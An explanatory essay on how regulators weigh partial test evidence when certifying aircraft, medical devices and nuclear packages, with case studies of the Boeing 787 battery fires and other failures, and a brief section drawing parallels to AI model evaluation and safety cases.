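# Partial test evidence in the safety certification of complex systems

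## What a safety certificate claims and what evidence can support it

In safety certification, a regulator decides whether a company may put a potentially dangerous product, such as an airliner, a heart valve or a cask for spent nuclear fuel, into use. The company, called the applicant, must supply the evidence. For a complex product, that evidence almost never includes a test of the complete system in every condition it will meet. Applicants instead test components, earlier versions, scale models and a selection of conditions, then use analysis to infer from the results how the complete system will behave. These results are partial test evidence, and they can mislead. A component may pass its test although the complete system has a fault, or a sound design may fail because the specimen tested was unrepresentative. How a regulator should treat these two cases, and whether it should treat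 them alike, depends first on what a certificate claims.

### Who applies and who decides

In US civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for each new design of aircraft, engine or propeller. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.21 Issue of type certificate* requires the applicant to submit the type design (the drawings and specifications that define the product), test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the product meets the airworthiness requirements, or that other factors compensate for any it misses and provide an equivalent level of safety. For an aircraft, it must also find that no feature makes it unsafe "for the category in which certification is requested". The applicant does most of the testing, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.33* (2013) requires it to make all the inspections and tests necessary to determine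 compliance.

In FAA vocabulary, applicants show compliance and the agency finds it. The FAA's *Means of Compliance Considerations* (AC 21-60), a draft of non-binding guidance, adds that applicants must certify that they have complied, but states that "[i]t is the FAA who determines whether the applicant has shown compliance." Europe divides the work in much the same way. The applicant proposes how it will demonstrate compliance, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the proposal, according to the agency's presentation notes, *Additional information and links* (2026). EASA examines some projects more deeply than others and has published criteria for deciding how deeply to look (EASA, 2024).

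An application without evidence fails because the applicant must show that the system is safe and the regulator must find that it is. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 860.7* (2012), which governs how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical devices, requires the manufacturer to provide adequate, valid scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Failure to do so may itself support a decision to put the device in class III, which requires approval before sale, even if nobody has proved the device dangerous.

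A regulator certifies a particular design for a stated use, which is a narrower claim than "this product is safe". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a type certificate includes the type design, so it covers an individual aircraft only to the extent that the manufacturer built it to that design. Certification flight tests help determine the aircraft's operating limitations. For medical devices, the FDA considers whom the device is for, what conditions of use its labelling prescribes, and how the probable benefit compares with the probable injury. A device can be safe enough for one group of patients but not for another, so a test that supports its use in the first group may provide little support for its use in the second.

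### Why the evidence is partial

Some tests would destroy the product or endanger the people running them. No one ditches a new airliner in the sea with passengers aboard to test whether they can escape. Other tests would take too long. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours. Cost usually limits testing before either of these problems does. Each full-scale destructive test uses up a finished product, and every additional combination of weight, speed, weather and fault requires another run.

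Regulators have therefore written partial evidence into many of their rules. It comes in several kinds:

- Component tests. FAA guidance of 1990, since replaced, gave methods for fire-testing the materials and components of an engine installation.
- Tests of an earlier or similar version. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.562*, an aircraft seat must either pass dynamic crash tests with a 170-pound dummy or rely on "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat".
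- Scale-model tests. An applicant who wants approval for ditching, an emergency landing on water, must investigate the airplane's probable behaviour. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.801 Ditching* accepts model tests for this, or comparison with similar airplanes whose ditching characteristics engineers already know.
- Tests in selected conditions. For packages that carry radioactive material, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 71.71 Normal conditions of transport* prescribes a water spray, a free drop, a compression test and a penetration test, among other conditions. These stand in for whatever handlers and vehicles will do to the package in ordinary service.
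- Small samples. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets the applicant put "a specimen or scale model" of such a package through the tests, under the NRC's *§ 71.41 Demonstration of compliance*. One specimen can then stand for every package that follows it.

These kinds of partial evidence overlap, and their gaps add up. The package rule allows a separate specimen for each of the drop, compression and penetration tests, provided each specimen has first undergone the water spray test. A single package does not have to undergo all of them, so the results do not show how a package already dented by a fall would bear a heavy load.

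Some rules also state when a partial test can support a conclusion about the whole. The 2002 transport rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, require testers of radioactive-material packages to account for differences between what they test and the real packages and their contents. The rules allow scale models only if the model keeps the features that matter to the investigation, and only where engineering experience has shown such tests to be suitable for design. The tester must also consider adjusting details such as the diameter of the penetrating rod, since a full-size rod would spread its impact over too much of a small model. The rules encourage the use of harmless substitute contents, provided the results take the radioactivity of the real contents into account.

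### Means of compliance

Before testing starts, the applicant and regulator agree on the means of compliance, which are the ways the applicant will show that the product meets each requirement. In its draft AC 21-60, the FAA groups these into design review, analysis, testing and inspection, and notes that an applicant may need more than one for a single requirement. The FAA doesn't prescribe its own codes for the means of compliance but accepts the European ones, which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority also lists in *Appendix A to AMC 21.A.15(b) Means of compliance codes*.

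| Code | Means of compliance | Group | Documents the applicant supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC0 | Compliance statement, reference to design data, choice of methods and factors, definitions | Engineering evaluation | Design data, recorded statements |
| MC1 | Design review | Engineering evaluation | Descriptions, drawings |
| MC2 | Calculation or analysis | Engineering evaluation | Substantiation reports |
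| MC3 | Safety assessment | Engineering evaluation | Safety analysis |
| MC4 | Laboratory tests | Tests | Test programmes, reports and interpretations |
| MC5 | Ground tests on related products | Tests | As for MC4 |
| MC6 | Flight tests | Tests | As for MC4 |
| MC7 | Design inspection or audit | Inspection | Inspection or audit reports |
| MC8 | Simulation | Tests | As for MC4 |
| MC9 | Equipment qualification | Equipment qualification | May draw on all the other means, at the level of a single piece of equipment |

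The codes only label routes to compliance, so a higher number does not mean stronger evidence. The European table classes simulation as a test, while the FAA draft classes computer modelling and simulation as analysis. A statement that an applicant "tested" a condition can therefore mean different things, and a reader needs the underlying report to know what was done.

The FAA draft limits which methods can be used alone. A review of drawings may be enough for a removable fastener that meets an industry specification, or for an aluminium alloy whose strength has an accepted statistical value. For autopilots, stall prevention systems, wheel brakes and other complex or interconnected equipment, the agency calls it imperative to combine design review with tests, analysis or inspection. A drawing review alone also cannot satisfy requirements that expressly specify a test or an inspection, such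 as those on flight performance and handling for transport aircraft.

The FAA does not automatically accept analysis either. According to the draft, it "approves the data, not the analytical technique" and keeps no list of approved computer codes or formulas. An applicant who uses a respected program must still show that the particular output is valid and that the design stays within the program's assumptions.

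### A rule that accepts substitutes for the full test

Engine fires on transport aircraft show how far a regulator may go in accepting partial evidence. One run of rules covers fire protection around the engines: firewalls, fuel shutoffs, extinguishers, fire detectors. The obvious way to check compliance is to build the whole installation and set fire to it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1207 Compliance*, in a text dating from 1978, names that full-scale fire test first and then accepts "one or more" of four alternatives, unless another provision specifies otherwise:

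- tests of similar powerplant configurations;
- tests of components;
- service experience of aircraft with similar powerplant configurations;
- analysis.

Read literally, the rule permits four kinds of evidence without ranking them, and it would let an applicant rely on analysis alone. But the FAA must still find that the product complies, so an applicant can carry out a permitted method properly and still fail to convince the agency.

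### Admissibility, weight and sufficiency

The engine-fire rule covers only one of three questions that people often confuse. Admissibility is whether a result may count towards a given safety claim. Weight is how much an admitted result should influence the decision. Sufficiency is whether the whole body of evidence is enough for the certificate.

Suppose a fuel shutoff valve has survived a flame on a test bench. The result is admissible because the rule allows component tests. Its weight depends on how closely the flame, airflow and mounting match those in the aircraft. (The FAA makes a related judgment for airframes when it classifies structures by how new their designs are.) Even a perfect bench test of the valve cannot be sufficient, because it does not test the firewall or the detectors.

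People make mistakes when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. An applicant may reason that the system complies because the rule permits component tests and the components passed. The opposite mistake, which is easier to miss, is to set aside an unfavourable result because it does not prove the system unsafe. Hardly any single result in a certification file proves anything about the whole system by itself, so excluding results for that reason would also exclude nearly all the favourable ones.

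The FDA's device rule separates the three questions unusually well. A manufacturer may submit any form of evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence", which ranges from well-controlled trials to well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. The principles of a well-controlled trial (a stated objective, comparable groups, steps against bias) help the agency assess the weight of other evidence. Finally, the agency judges whether the evidence "taken as a whole" is adequate.

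Under the same rule, whether evidence is admissible also depends on whether it is used to show that a device is safe or to question its safety. Isolated case reports, random experience and unsubstantiated opinions cannot help to show that a device is safe, but the FDA may consider them in identifying devices whose safety is questionable. This asymmetry is deliberate, and it is reasonable because a weak report of injury can justify further investigation even if it is not good evidence of how often injuries happen.

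### Courts exclude, regulators decline to credit

US courts treat admissibility as a separate, formal step. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for ensuring that the scientific testimony they admit is relevant and reliable. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Court dealt with a problem familiar to certification engineers. Robert Joiner, an electrician, had repaired transformers whose fluid was contaminated with toxic chemicals called PCBs. He claimed that the PCBs had promoted his small-cell lung cancer. His experts relied in part on experiments in which infant mice developed cancer after massive doses of PCBs were injected into the abdominal cavity or the stomach. Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and his cancer was of a different type. No study had found that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice, and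 one of the experts admitted that no study had found that they did so in any other species.

His experts also cited four studies of human populations. In two of them, the researchers did not link PCBs to lung cancer. The third concerned a mineral oil and did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also eaten toxic rice oil. The trial judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling because a court may find "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

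Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion for the Court was narrower than its reputation. He wrote that the issue was whether these animal studies supported these experts' opinions, not whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion. The Court also held that appeal judges must review decisions to admit evidence and decisions to exclude it by the same standard. This is a kind of symmetric evidence rule, but it applies to appellate review rather than to weighing results. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022), amendments in 2000 added *Joiner*'s approach to the federal rule on expert testimony.

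The opinion does blur the line between admissibility and sufficiency. The Court was ruling on admissibility, but it approved the exclusion because the studies were "not sufficient, whether individually or in combination", to support the experts' conclusions. Green and Sanders, writing in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, trace much of the courts' continuing confusion over expert evidence to the unsettled relationship between the two. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, points out that plaintiffs who lose their expert proof on a crucial issue cannot win and usually never reach a jury.

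Regulators usually keep an inadequate test report on file and decline to credit it, rather than hold a hearing to exclude it. The FDA may receive a document and not rely on it. The FAA may ask for additional substantiation or not make the finding that the applicant needs. Its draft AC 21-60 reports that the agency has found non-compliances and unsafe conditions where applicants relied on design review and reused earlier data. The draft expects applicants to show anew, for each affected area, why the old data are valid for the new design. This is the same problem as the "analytical gap". Declining to credit a result is more flexible than excluding it, because later evidence can restore the value of a result still on file. It is also harder for outsiders to see, since the regulator need not issue a separate ruling with reasons that someone can appeal.

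The effect of a gap between test conditions and real ones depends on who has the burden of proof. Joiner had to show harm, so the differences between mice and humans weakened his case and helped the manufacturers. A company applying for a certificate has to show safety, so an equally large gap between the test and the real system ought to count against the company.

### The counterparts in AI

Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar problem but use different terms. A model is a trained program, such as the language model behind a chatbot. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one point in its training, so a developer can test one checkpoint and release another. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, and evaluators may test a model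 with or without them. Developers often report the testing in a system card when they release a model. A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from older safety-critical industries, and the argument serves roughly the same purpose as an applicant's compliance reports. The main difference is that no US regulator issues a type certificate for an AI model, so the developer usually both makes the case that the model is safe enough and decides whether to accept it.

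## Whether the tested article matches the one in service

Representativeness is how closely the tested article and the test conditions match the system and its use in the respects that affect safety. A test wing in the wrong colour still represents the production wing, but one with its internal ribs further apart may not, even if it looks identical. Either the article or the conditions can be unrepresentative on their own, since testers can load a production wing in the wrong way or apply the right loads to a poor copy.

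An applicant who wants credit for a partial test must therefore work out which similarities between the tested article and the one in service matter for safety, then show that those similarities hold. The FAA has written guidance on how to do this for aircraft structures.

### How the FAA sorts aircraft structures

The FAA's advisory circular AC 25.307-1, *Proof of Structure* (2014), gives the method. It is guidance, so an applicant may propose another method, and the FAA may ask for more evidence than the circular describes.

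The structure of a transport airplane must carry its limit load, the greatest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry its ultimate load, normally 1.5 times the limit load, without failing. The applicant has to show both for every critical loading condition. Since nobody can test them all, the FAA expects analysis to supply much of the evidence, and most structural tests serve mainly to show that the analysis is reliable. The agency readily trusts standard engineering formulas where the load paths, the routes forces take through a structure, are well defined. But it considers computer models of complex structures reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

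The applicant starts by putting the structure into one of three classes.

| Class | Definition | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Design concepts or materials differ significantly from those of tested designs, or analysis backed by earlier tests does not adequately predict the behaviour | Analysis, with new strength tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Design concepts and materials are similar or comparable to those of an existing tested design | Analysis validated by earlier tests, with limited additional testing |
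| Derivative/similar | Design concepts, stress levels and materials are nearly identical to those on which engineers validated the analysis | Analysis supported by earlier tests, possibly with no new test |

An applicant who calls a structure new does not have to defend the choice. Either of the other labels saves testing, and the FAA wants a justification for it. The justification should consider how accurate or conservative the analytical methods are, and compare the structure with previously tested ones in at least these respects:

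- external loads, such as the bending, shear and twisting that act on the part;
- internal loads, meaning the stresses and strains that result inside it;
- design concepts, including details, geometry, structural arrangement and load paths;
- material properties;
- test experience, meaning the load levels that earlier tests reached and the lessons engineers drew from them;
- deflections and deformations, or how far the part bends and how its shape changes;
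- the extent of extrapolation from the stress levels in the tests.

Even when two structures match in shape and metal, one may carry much higher stresses than the other. If stresses in the new structure will be 20% above any in the old test, the analyst is extrapolating to a range that nobody has checked. Metal yields and thin panels buckle at thresholds, so a model that was accurate below a threshold can be badly wrong above it.

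The comparison is with a structure that someone has tested, which guards against drift. Suppose a manufacturer produces five derivatives in a row, each with stresses 6% higher than the last. Every one is nearly identical to its predecessor, yet the fifth works at stresses about 34% above those of the original test article. An applicant who compared it only with the fourth would miss this. (AI developers face the same temptation when they reuse results from one model to the next.)

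### How much new testing each class needs

In deciding how much testing is needed, the FAA considers the class, what a failure would do to the airplane as a whole, and whether a failure could release heavy items inside the cabin and injure people. Relevant service experience may also count.

New structure normally needs tests of large sections, complete components such as a wing, or a nearly complete airframe. The applicant runs enough tests at limit load to check the deformation and to compare the measured distribution of internal loads with the predicted one. Ultimate-load tests are harder to repeat because they often bend the specimen permanently. The applicant must choose which load cases to test, based on the number of specimens, the spare strength predicted by analysis and the results of smaller tests. It may combine several load cases, each critical for a different section of the structure,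 in one test. This saves specimens but produces a pattern of loading that the airplane may never experience in flight.

For similar new structure, the amount of additional testing depends on the degree of change. In the FAA's example, a change in rib spacing forces the applicant to extensively modify a computer model validated on the older design. Additional tests may then be necessary, but the applicant can still use the old results where they apply.

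An applicant may also rely on tests alone, either by choice or because no reliable analysis exists. The tests must then cover all the critical design loads and allow for the chance that the specimen is stronger than later production parts. Regulators rarely put a number on such a difference, but where a flight load has only a single path through a metal structure, the applicant can multiply the test load by 1.15 instead of analyzing in detail how the material varies. If the ultimate load is 1.5 times the limit load, the specimen must survive 1.725 times the limit load. The FAA does not require this correction where the load has several paths.

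### A heavier derivative

The FAA's example of the lightest class is an airplane whose weight has increased. The loads are higher, so the manufacturer thickens some elements and enlarges some fasteners, but the materials and general geometry stay the same. In that case the agency could accept the revised analysis with the original tests as support.

For example, suppose the loads on a wing rise by 10% and the manufacturer makes the load-bearing skin 10% thicker. Stress is load divided by cross-sectional area, so it doesn't change, and the analyst does not have to extrapolate beyond the tested stress. The thicker skin also makes the wing about 10% stiffer in bending, so the deflection hardly changes. A bolt's resistance to shearing grows with the square of its diameter, so bolts about 5% wider can carry the additional load. Thin panels gain margin against buckling, because a flat panel's buckling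 load rises roughly with the cube of its thickness, here by about 33%.

The conclusion depends on the changes staying in proportion. If the manufacturer thickens the skin by only 4%, the stress rises by about 6% and the original test no longer covers it. If it instead widens the gap between the ribs by 10%, the long stiffeners between them can buckle at a load about 17% lower, because buckling resistance falls with the square of the unsupported length. Engineers understand the effects of thickening better, even though it changes the weight more, which is why the FAA treats changed rib spacing as a possible reason for new tests and thicker elements as a possible reason to do without them.

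Even the proportionate change needs a comparison of material properties, because thick aluminium plate does not always have the same strength as thin plate of the same alloy.

### When the test and the analysis disagree

The FAA expects an investigation whenever test results do not correlate with the analysis, even if the specimen withstands ultimate load. If a wing survives its test but bends in an unexpected way, the applicant still has to explain why. The wing may have been strong enough for reasons the analyst did not understand, and those reasons may not apply to the next version.

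The investigation covers the specimen, the applied loads, the calculated loads and the structural analysis. It may end in a corrected model, a redesigned part or more tests. If the specimen broke early, the applicant has to find the cause. Whether it needs another test depends on how well it understands the failure and whether the original test can still validate the analysis. An applicant can therefore attribute an early failure to a faulty test rig only after establishing that the rig was the cause.

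### One nail test on a Boeing 787 battery

The Boeing 787 shows what can happen when an applicant relies on a match that nobody has checked this closely. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the history in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

The airplane has two lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity. Each battery holds eight cells in an aluminium case. Boeing contracted the French company Thales to design the electrical power conversion equipment, and Thales subcontracted the batteries to GS Yuasa of Japan.

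A short circuit inside a lithium-ion cell can start thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure that ends with the cell venting smoke and sometimes flammable liquid. The failure of one cell is manageable if it does not spread to neighbouring cells. The FAA had no adequate rules for such batteries on large airplanes, so it wrote nine special conditions for the 787 in 2007. The second condition required the design to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

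In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged preproduction battery to create a short circuit. The pierced cell heated up and vented smoke. The cells beside it became warmer, but none vented. On the airplane, a ground wire connects the battery case to a return path for current, but the test had no such wire. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) adds that GS Yuasa did not connect the battery charger or control the ambient temperature.

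Boeing concluded from this test and the service record of a similar cell that an internal short circuit would at worst heat one cell and release smoke that the airplane's ventilation could handle. It expected no spread to other cells, no fire and no explosion. The FAA heard the test result at a briefing while Boeing was finalising the technical requirements for the battery. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, the certification plan that the FAA approved in January 2007 included no internal short circuit test. Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause the uncontrolled increase that the second special condition prohibited.

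A development test that the FAA had never required thus removed the need for a certification test. It was a weak substitute. The NTSB pointed out that GS Yuasa had not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature of 70°C, had not fully reproduced the installation on the airplane and had not repeated the test on several batteries. The companies said that they had carried out other nail tests on batteries, but they had no records for the investigators to review. The test also used a preproduction battery with a different arrangement of vent discs from the certified design, and GS Yuasa and Thales redesigned the battery twice after the test.

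Both redesigns followed failures. In the same month as the nail test, a development battery went into thermal runaway and started a fire at the company that made the charger. Nobody established the cause, but investigators suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and at least one other had then been overcharged. In 2009, a single cell vented during a test of the complete electrical system, and the failure did not spread. A Boeing representative later cited this as further evidence that cell failures stay contained. The NTSB rejected that argument because the 2009 test had not examined the factors that determine whether a failure spreads.

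### A failure rate borrowed from industrial cells

Boeing also needed an estimate of how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had no service history for the aircraft cell, so it used the record of about 14,000 of its large industrial cells, which had a similar mechanical design and manufacturing process and had never failed. GS Yuasa calculated a failure rate from that record, at a confidence level the Japan Transport Safety Board gives as 60%, and Boeing arrived at about one venting in 10 million flight hours.

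The two cells had slightly different chemistry, which GS Yuasa argued could alter the effects of a failure but not its probability. They differed more in how customers used them. GS Yuasa had mainly compared the cells' designs and manufacturing, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of their operating environments or of how hard and how often each application would charge and discharge them. Repeated changes of altitude, for instance, would stress the aircraft cells but not the industrial ones. For a wing, the FAA's list would have explicitly included external and internal loads in the comparison.

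On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston. A mechanic found two flames at the connector of the auxiliary power unit battery. The passengers and crew had already left, and one firefighter suffered minor injuries. The airplane had flown only 169 hours. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the airplane climbed over Japan. The pilots landed at Takamatsu, where four passengers were slightly hurt in the evacuation. In both batteries, one cell had failed and the failure had spread to other cells. The FAA grounded the 787s in the United States on the day of the second event.

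The worldwide fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then. Boeing's estimated rate implied about 0.005 ventings in that time, but there had been two. A third cell vented in January 2014, on a 787 at Narita airport near Tokyo. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *JTSB Safety Recommendation to the FAA* (2014) compares the certification estimate of less than one venting with smoke in 10 million flight hours with the three cell-heating events that occurred in less than 250,000. The observed rate was at least 120 times the estimate.

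The count in this comparison combines two versions, because Boeing had modified the battery and its installation before the third event, at Narita. After one cell failed there, the other seven kept producing a normal voltage, and a new steel enclosure sent the vented material out of the airplane. The event is evidence against the estimate of how often cells fail, but it does not show that the modified battery let a failure spread.

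### What the later tests varied

After the two events of January 2013, investigators in the United States and Japan repeated the nail test under different conditions. The NTSB gives the temperatures of its own tests and, in its final report, those of the Japanese tests.

| Test | Battery case | Battery temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, November 2006 | Not grounded | Not controlled; near that of the equipment bay in flight | Only the pierced cell vented |
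| Japan Transport Safety Board, November 2013 | Grounded | 30°C | Failure spread |
| Japan Transport Safety Board, November 2013 | Grounded | 70°C | Failure spread |
| Japan Transport Safety Board, November 2013 | Not grounded | 30°C | Only the pierced cell vented |
| NTSB, March 2014 | Grounded | 11 to 14°C | Only the pierced cell vented |
| NTSB, March 2014 | Not grounded | 70°C | All eight cells vented |

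In one of the Japanese tests with a ground wire, four cells had vented when the investigators stopped the test. In the other, all eight vented within 46 minutes. The Japan Transport Safety Board reported that the battery went into thermal runaway with the ground wire but not without it. It proposed that the first cell swells and touches a metal brace bar, a large current then flows through the case to ground, and electrical arcing helps to heat the other cells. Without a ground connection, the current does not have that path. The board concluded that the 2006 battery very likely did not go into thermal runaway because its case was not grounded, and that it had been inappropriate to omit the certification test on the basis of that result.

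The American tests only partly fit this explanation. The grounded battery showed arcing but lost only one cell, while the ungrounded battery lost all eight. However, the NTSB changed both the grounding and the temperature between its two tests, so the results cannot separate their effects. The Japanese tests at 30°C come closer to isolating the effect of the ground wire, but the ungrounded battery apparently had no charger connected either, and the wire in the grounded tests differed from the airplane's in material and length. Each test used a single battery, so chance could also account for some of the differences.

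Electrical connections and temperature can probably both affect whether a failure spreads. The 2006 test left out the ground wire and the upper part of the temperature range, so it could not rule out a spreading failure in service.

None of the tests in the NTSB letter fully reproduced the damage in Boston. The grounded battery reproduced the arcing. The hot battery reproduced the spread from cell to cell, but investigators believed the Boston failure had spread at an ordinary temperature for the equipment bay. The American test setup also omitted some of the airplane's electrical paths, including the shielding of the signal wires and the contact through the mounting rails. In tests on single cells, the maximum temperature at the same point on the case ranged from about 240 to 375°C, depending on whether testers created the short circuit with a nail, an indentation or a heated pad.

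It is also difficult to decide what conditions a test should represent. GS Yuasa's test was at about the temperature of a typical flight, but the battery's approved range extended to 70°C, and a test at a typical temperature is weak evidence about the top of that range. The NTSB asked the FAA to require tests that replicate the installation on the aircraft and use the conditions that produce the most severe outcome. Those two aims can conflict, since the worst combination of conditions may rarely or never occur in service. If the battery passes the severe test, that result better supports a claim that something will not happen anywhere in the approved range. If it fails, someone still has to judge whether the combination could occur.

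Boeing's eventual solution made the airplane less dependent on that judgement. It added insulation between the cells, a steel enclosure around the battery and a duct that carries smoke overboard. If one cell's failure spreads, the enclosure should protect the rest of the airplane. The NTSB quotes an industry guideline that had suggested this approach. Where a wrong assumption could seriously reduce safety, the guideline suggested showing that the design limits the consequences of the error.

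### Drawings in place of a functional test

Boeing and its suppliers did test a battery, but on the Gulfstream G-IV business jet, a review of drawings took the place of a test on the airplane. The G-IV has a gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still so that wind cannot damage them while the airplane is parked. To guard against takeoff with the lock on, an interlock was supposed to stop the throttle levers after about six degrees of travel.

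On 31 May 2014, the pilots of a G-IV at Bedford, Massachusetts, tried to take off with the gust lock engaged. The airplane ran off the end of the runway and burned, killing all seven people on board. The NTSB's accident report AAR-15/03, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015), put the main responsibility on the pilots, who had not checked that the controls moved freely. It also found that the G-IV's throttle levers could travel three to four times as far as intended with the lock on. Gulfstream had used engineering drawings to show that the interlock meant to limit this travel complied, and the FAA had not noticed the fault.

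The drawings showed what the designers intended, but the levers on the finished airplane behaved differently. A simple functional test would have been to engage the lock, push the levers and measure how far they moved. An engineer can check the size of a bolt from a drawing, but has to test a mechanism whose behaviour depends on how several parts fit and move together.

The FAA's draft circular AC 21-60 warns of a related mistake, excessive reliance on design data that the agency has already approved. That approval shows that the data were good enough for an earlier design and installation. If the applicant changes the parts around a component, its loads, heat exposure or electrical connections can change even though its drawings stay the same.

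### Similarity as a judgement

Sociologists of technology have argued that problems of this kind are inherent in testing. In *Testing – One, Two, Three … Testing!* (1993), Trevor Pinch pointed out that people can draw conclusions about actual use from a test only if they judge the two to be similar. Any two situations are alike in some ways and different in others, so somebody has to decide which differences matter, and they cannot get the answer from the test result.

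*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missiles, describes this problem. The United States measured the accuracy of its missiles by firing them from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. Critics could accept those measurements, but they doubted that the results would hold for missiles launched from operational silos in wartime and flown over the Arctic.

John Downer's *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) is about bird-strike tests in civil aviation, in which engine makers fire dead birds into running jet engines to show that the engines can withstand a strike. Experts have disagreed about the number, weight and speed of the birds, and about whether a bird fired from a gun is a fair substitute for a live one in a flock. Regulators can specify all of these so that every manufacturer runs the same test, but that test may still be a poor match for what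 happens in the air.

More testing alone does not end such an argument. A sceptic in 2006 could have objected that GS Yuasa had not grounded the battery. If the company had added a ground wire and repeated the test, the sceptic could then have objected to the temperature, and after that to the nail, which may not produce the same short circuit as a fault that develops inside the cell. Each new test resolves one objection, but people must still assume that the remaining differences are harmless. People can also use those differences to dismiss an unwelcome result as unrepresentative, as US nuclear officials did with the Semiscale reactor tests.

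The argument is sound, but some judgements of similarity are better than others. The Japanese investigators included a ground wire and a charger because the airplane has them, and they got a different result from GS Yuasa's. Their tests were still imperfect, but they matched the airplane more closely. The events in Boston and Takamatsu also showed that Boeing had been wrong about the spread of a cell failure, whatever the merits of the nail test.

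The FAA's factors for structures improve the judgement because the applicant must defend any claim of similarity and discuss loads and extrapolation, even when the shape and the metal are familiar. They also produce a written comparison that another engineer can challenge. The most valuable check may be the one on disagreement between test and analysis, because it can reveal that an analyst wrongly predicted how a wing would bend even when the wing survives. Boeing's specification for the 787 battery, by contrast, set no requirement for the battery's performance with one cell in thermal runaway, so GS Yuasa's qualification tests did not measure it.

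The FAA lists factors to consider but gives no figure that separates "similar or comparable" from "nearly identical", and an applicant with a strong interest in avoiding a test will be drawn to the more generous reading. The agency leaves room for additions to the list, but engineers cannot add a difference they have not thought of. The entries for aircraft structures reflect long experience of loading airframes until they bend or break. Engineers had no comparable experience with large lithium-ion batteries on airliners. The Japan Transport Safety Board observed that the standards for these batteries covered temperature, humidity and inertia, but possibly did not deal properly with the electrical environment, which would include the missing ground wire.

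## Whether component results add up to a result for the system

Even if an applicant shows that every tested component matches the one in service and passed its test, the regulator must still decide whether those results support certifying the complete system. Sometimes they do, since airliners fly safely with engines, tyres and instruments that different companies tested separately. But the inference depends on how the components fit together, which a test of a single component cannot check.

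### What the inference assumes

An argument from safe components to a safe system needs four premises:

- Complete requirements. The requirements on the components cover every hazard of the system.
- Known interfaces. Engineers have identified everything that passes between components, such as force, heat, current and data, and have tested each component with realistic inputs.
- Independent failures. One component's failure does not make another's more likely, or engineers have allowed for the connection.
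- No hazard from interaction alone. The system cannot become dangerous while every component works as specified.

Requirements can be sensible and still incomplete. An Airbus A320's ground spoilers and reverse thrust slow the airplane after landing but would be dangerous in the air, so the designers allowed them to activate only after signs of a landing, such as weight on both main landing gears. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa pilots who expected a crosswind at Warsaw touched down on one side first, on a wet runway. The other side took about nine seconds to settle, and the spoilers and reverse thrust stayed off until then. The airplane ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The landing logic had met its requirements, but they did not cover that kind of landing.

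Component tests can miss simpler mistakes at interfaces. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because one team's software gave thruster impulses in pound-force seconds and another team's read them as newton seconds, an error of a factor of about 4.45. Each program could pass tests in its own units. In its nail test on the 787 battery, GS Yuasa left out an interface, a ground wire.

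Less than three months after losing the orbiter, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because of an interaction between parts that each worked as designed. Investigators thought that the lander's legs had jolted as they unfolded, that sensors had registered the jolt as a touchdown, and that the software had then shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. They had no data from the descent to confirm this. The accident could also count as a gap in the requirements, because the software requirements did not mention the false signals. Engineers had tested the legs and sensors together, but with the sensors wrongly wired, and they did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

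### Two channels with a shared weakness

Designers often install a second channel that can take over if the first fails. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in one million demands (1,000 × 1,000).

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a mistake by the crew that maintains them. These common-cause failures occur at a rate of 0.05 × 1/1,000, or once in 20,000 demands. The other 95% coincide by chance only about 0.9 times in a million demands, so they hardly affect the total. The pair therefore fails about 50 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

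| Number of channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures disable every channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 20,000 |

Adding a third channel barely reduces the risk of failure, because the shared cause disables that channel too. To reduce common-cause failures to one in a million, engineers would have to cut the fraction of failures that have a shared cause from 5% to 0.1%.

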